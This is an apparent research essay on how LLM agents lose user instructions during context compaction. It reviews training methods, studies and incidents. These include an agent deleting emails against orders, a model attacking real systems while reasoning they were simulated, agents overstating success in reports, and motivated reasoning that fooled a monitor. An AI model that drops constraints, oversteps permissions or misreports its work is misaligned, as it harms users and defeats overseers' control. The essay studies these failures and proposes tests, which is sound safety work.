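*RAGEN-2* (2026) describes a way to measure such dependence across many questions. The method compares the probability of a piece of reasoning given the question that produced it with its probability given other questions. If the two probabilities are about the same, the reasoning has become a template. The sucrose solution would pass this test easily, even though its final answer was the same as the wheel's. The measure uses the probabilities of written text, so it doesn't examine internal states directly either.

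A more direct test would be to train probes on a model's internal states before and after collapse, as Ivashkov and colleagues did with their encoders. The probes could predict the question's subject, the quantities in it or the correct answer. If they worked equally well after collapse, the model would have kept that information and changed only how it used it. None of these language-model studies reports such a test.

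## Language-model agents that rewrite their own record of a task

Researchers would need probes to find out what a collapsed language model still represents. An agent that works on one task for hours is easier to inspect because it keeps much of its picture of the task as text, including the user's request, its own reasoning, the commands it has run and their output. All of this has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. When the window is nearly full, the agent writes a summary and continues from that, a process developers call context compaction.

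### The summary as a state map

Li, Hou and colleagues describe a typical version in *CompactionRL* (2026):

1. The agent adds each action and its result to the history until the remaining space falls below a threshold, which was 10,240 tokens in their experiments.
2. A fixed instruction asks the model to summarise the goal, the work done, unresolved errors and likely next steps.
3. The software replaces the history with the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns.
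4. The agent carries on. At the next compaction, it summarises the old summary along with everything since.

The summary is a state map that the agent writes itself. Suppose one user asks an agent to clear out an inbox, and another asks for the same thing but wants to approve every deletion. If both summaries read "delete promotional emails", the agent can no longer tell the two requests apart.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that discarded information doesn't reach the model in later steps. An agent can sometimes recover a lost fact by rereading its files, but a user's instruction may exist only in the conversation. *Slipstream* (2026) points out that the agent's later behaviour can't reveal the loss, because every later step depends on the summary.

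### What memory training rewards

Reinforcement learning can train an agent to write better summaries. In *MEM1* (2025), Zhou, Qu and colleagues train an agent that rewrites a single passage of notes and reasoning at every turn, while the software deletes the older turns. *MemAgent* (2025), by Yu, Chen and colleagues, trains an agent to read a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens and overwrite a 1,024-token memory after each one. With this method, a 14-billion-parameter model answered 80% of questions correctly on texts of 7,000 tokens and 71% on texts of 3.5 million tokens.

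Developers now train coding agents this way too. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush) describes the method for a model from the coding company Cursor, and the training of the open model GLM-5.2 included CompactionRL. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a penalty for summaries that change the agent's behaviour.

| Method | Reward | When losing a constraint lowers the reward |
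|---|---|---|
| MEM1 | A correct answer, or the score from a simulated shop | If the answer or purchase gets worse |
| MemAgent | A correct final answer | If the answer becomes wrong |
| CompactionRL | Success at the task, shared by actions and summaries | If the task fails |
| RECAP | Success at the task, minus the penalty for changed behaviour | If the task fails or the agent's next actions change |

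MEM1 and MemAgent keep the original question in the agent's context, though the agent can still lose evidence. In CompactionRL, the agent keeps the user's instruction only if the summary includes it. Li and colleagues chose not to reward summary quality separately, because a hand-designed measure might not reflect which details the agent needs.

This may leave the agent with an incentive to forget. Suppose a user forbids changes to one file, but the tests that determine the reward don't check whether that file has changed. When the agent's summary includes the rule, the agent obeys it and passes the tests half the time. Without the rule, it changes the file and passes 60% of the time. Summaries that omit the rule then earn 0.1 more reward on average, so training would favour them even if the agent never considered whether to omit it. Hutter's criterion scores a state map by how well it predicts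 rewards, whereas these methods score it by how much reward follows.

RECAP's penalty compares the agent's action probabilities given the compacted context $\tilde h$ with those given the full history $h$:

$$D=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde h,s_j)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h,s_j)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_j$ is everything that happened between the compaction and token $j$ of the agent's later output. The penalty is large if the agent with the full history would have refused a step that the agent with the summary takes. Losing a rule doesn't add to the penalty if the agent would have ignored the rule anyway, or if the rule makes no difference before the next compaction. RECAP also keeps the original instruction word for word, which protects any rules in it. Compared with rewarding success alone, RECAP raised task success by 4.6 percentage points on a web-research test and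 4.3 on a coding test.

Two other methods reward the content of the memory more directly. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes CoMem, which rewards a summary if it leads to an action similar to the one the full history would produce. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) rewards an agent when its memory gains more of the true answer, which protects facts but not rules about how the agent should work.

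### How often instructions disappear

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. It deleted hundreds of emails and ignored repeated commands to stop, according to the OECD's incident record. Yue had to intervene in person. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Yue wrote that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

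In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation 100 times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent made unapproved deletions in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%).

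They also inserted 15 different constraints into long conversations, research sessions and tool-use records. The summarising systems kept 17% on average. No system kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that already occurred in real programming tasks.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) edited summaries to test whether agents break rules because the summary omits them or because long contexts make agents careless. Chen gave seven models workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, followed by a request that would break a rule. No model broke a rule that was still in its context, but after compaction the models did so 30% of the time. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rules throughout a long, uncompacted session. It broke them in 60% of cases when the summary omitted them, and in none when Chen put them back.

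Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when acting on its own summaries and 53% when acting on DeepSeek's, so its low rate depended on how it wrote summaries.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied longer programming tasks in which agents had to recreate an existing program. Three rules forbade copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.9, even though the agents were told to include constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

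Simple fixes work well. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy constraints from the user's messages into a separate list, which preserved over 90% of them. Chen reinserted the rules after each compaction, and violations fell to zero.

### Ordinary and convenient forgetting

Most forgetting makes a task harder. During one training run in *T1* (2026), 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because of a configuration error. The agents repeated finished work, and the average task grew from 22 turns to 30. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), 92.5% of runs that failed early had inherited at least one compaction error. Repeated work was again a common result of these errors.

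Losing a rule about approval or copying, by contrast, removes an obstacle. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6% of users' feature requirements but about 36% of their instructions on how to work and what to leave alone. The pattern is suggestive because keeping the feature requirements helps an agent finish, while keeping the other instructions often slows it down.

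But an agent could lose these rules for reasons other than convenience. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, which often doesn't include the rules. Wang and colleagues found that most summarising models kept constraints better when the constraints came late in the conversation. To show that convenience matters, a study would have to compare rules that hinder the agent with equally old rules that don't.

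Cheating in the program-recreation tasks began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules during compaction can't explain why it started. Salle and colleagues say the cheating may have caused the loss, because an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it. This would be a case of convenient forgetting, but they didn't test whether it happened.

An agent can also introduce convenient errors when it rewrites its record. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent had based that action on a specific entry in its summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in the earlier outputs, and 3 contradicted them.

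*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated success. One agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user that all the results would now appear, although the search page still requested only 100. These claims appeared in final reports to users. If an agent made the same claim in a summary it later relied on, it would treat the job as finished.

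### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

An agent can also keep an inconvenient fact in its context and explain it away. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced this behaviour by training Llama 3 8B, a small language model, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for recommending immediate payoffs over larger, later ones. They then gave the trained model written principles requiring the opposite and asked it to reason through them before answering.

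As training progressed, the models followed the principles less and misread or downplayed them more. A larger model rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its ratings were within one point of a human's in 46 of 50 cases. The main set-up may have encouraged rationalising, because in four of the five settings the prompt asked the model for its preferred answer before its reasoning about the principles. When Howe and Carroll simply told the models to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

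The reasoning also misled a monitor, a second model that checked the answers. A small monitor sometimes flagged a violation when given only the answer but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. A more capable monitor made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes a more serious case, in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

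In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. The September assessment withdraws that explanation and finds "biased reasoning" that favoured continuing the task. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise the same outputs as signs of a real system when they saw each one in isolation. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the fresh copies lacked the earlier context, including the instruction that gave the original model a reason to expect a simulation.

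Anthropic's edits to the transcript are better evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It had also noted at several points that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. So a mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the attack, and recklessness, which Anthropic also reports, probably contributed.

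The assessment reports a failure to weigh evidence. It doesn't show that the model's internal representation had changed or that it had stopped distinguishing real systems from simulated ones. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found only weak signs that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic found no single root cause. Biased reasoning didn't become more common during the reinforcement-learning runs it examined, which differs from Howe and Carroll's result, although they had deliberately trained their models towards the conflicting behaviour.

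### An experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to show an agent learning to drop inconvenient facts because doing so raises its reward. The closest is *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that overrate what is in their records but don't learn what to leave out. Each agent stores its past attempts with scores from a language model, often the agent itself, and reuses them on similar tasks. Wrong attempts get inflated scores, so the agent relies on its own mistakes. On a database-query test, agents reached 52.4% accuracy with no memory, 54.0% with self-graded memories, and 56.9% with corrected scores.

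A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same memory limit. Each task would be a programming job with ten required checks, one of which fails early and is hard to fix, and the agent would have to compact its history after seeing the failure. For one copy, a grader would read only the agent's final record and give a reward if the record mentions no unfinished work. This is an any-member merging rule, because a record consistent with both success and failure counts as success. For the other copy, a program would run all ten checks.

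The histories would also contain neutral facts of similar length, age and position. If $N$ is the share of neutral facts that survive compaction and $I$ is the share of inconvenient ones, the quantity of interest is

$$(N-I)_{\text{record}}-(N-I)_{\text{world}}$$

Ordinary forgetting should affect both copies equally and leave the difference between them near zero. If both copies kept 70% of neutral facts, but the copy judged by its record kept 30% of failures and the copy judged by the state of the world kept 65%, the difference would be 35 percentage points.

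The world-judged copy might learn to remember failures especially well because it has to fix them, which would also make the difference positive. The researchers would need to measure both copies' memory for failures before training and check that the record-judged copy's had got worse. They could also give both copies' summaries to an untrained agent, as Chen did with different models. If that agent stopped early only when working from the record-judged copy's summaries, the cause would be the missing facts and not a general habit of stopping early.

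A third copy could face tests that run in the real environment but ignore one of the user's rules. This setup is closer to how developers now train coding agents, and it would show whether the incentive in the forbidden-file example is strong enough to matter.

Even a clear result would show only that training had favoured convenient summaries. To test whether the agent was anticipating its reward, researchers could use the method that Højmark and colleagues applied to o3. They would teach some versions of the trained agent that the grader reads the record and others that it runs the checks, then see whether the agent leaves failures out of the record only when it expects the grader to read it.
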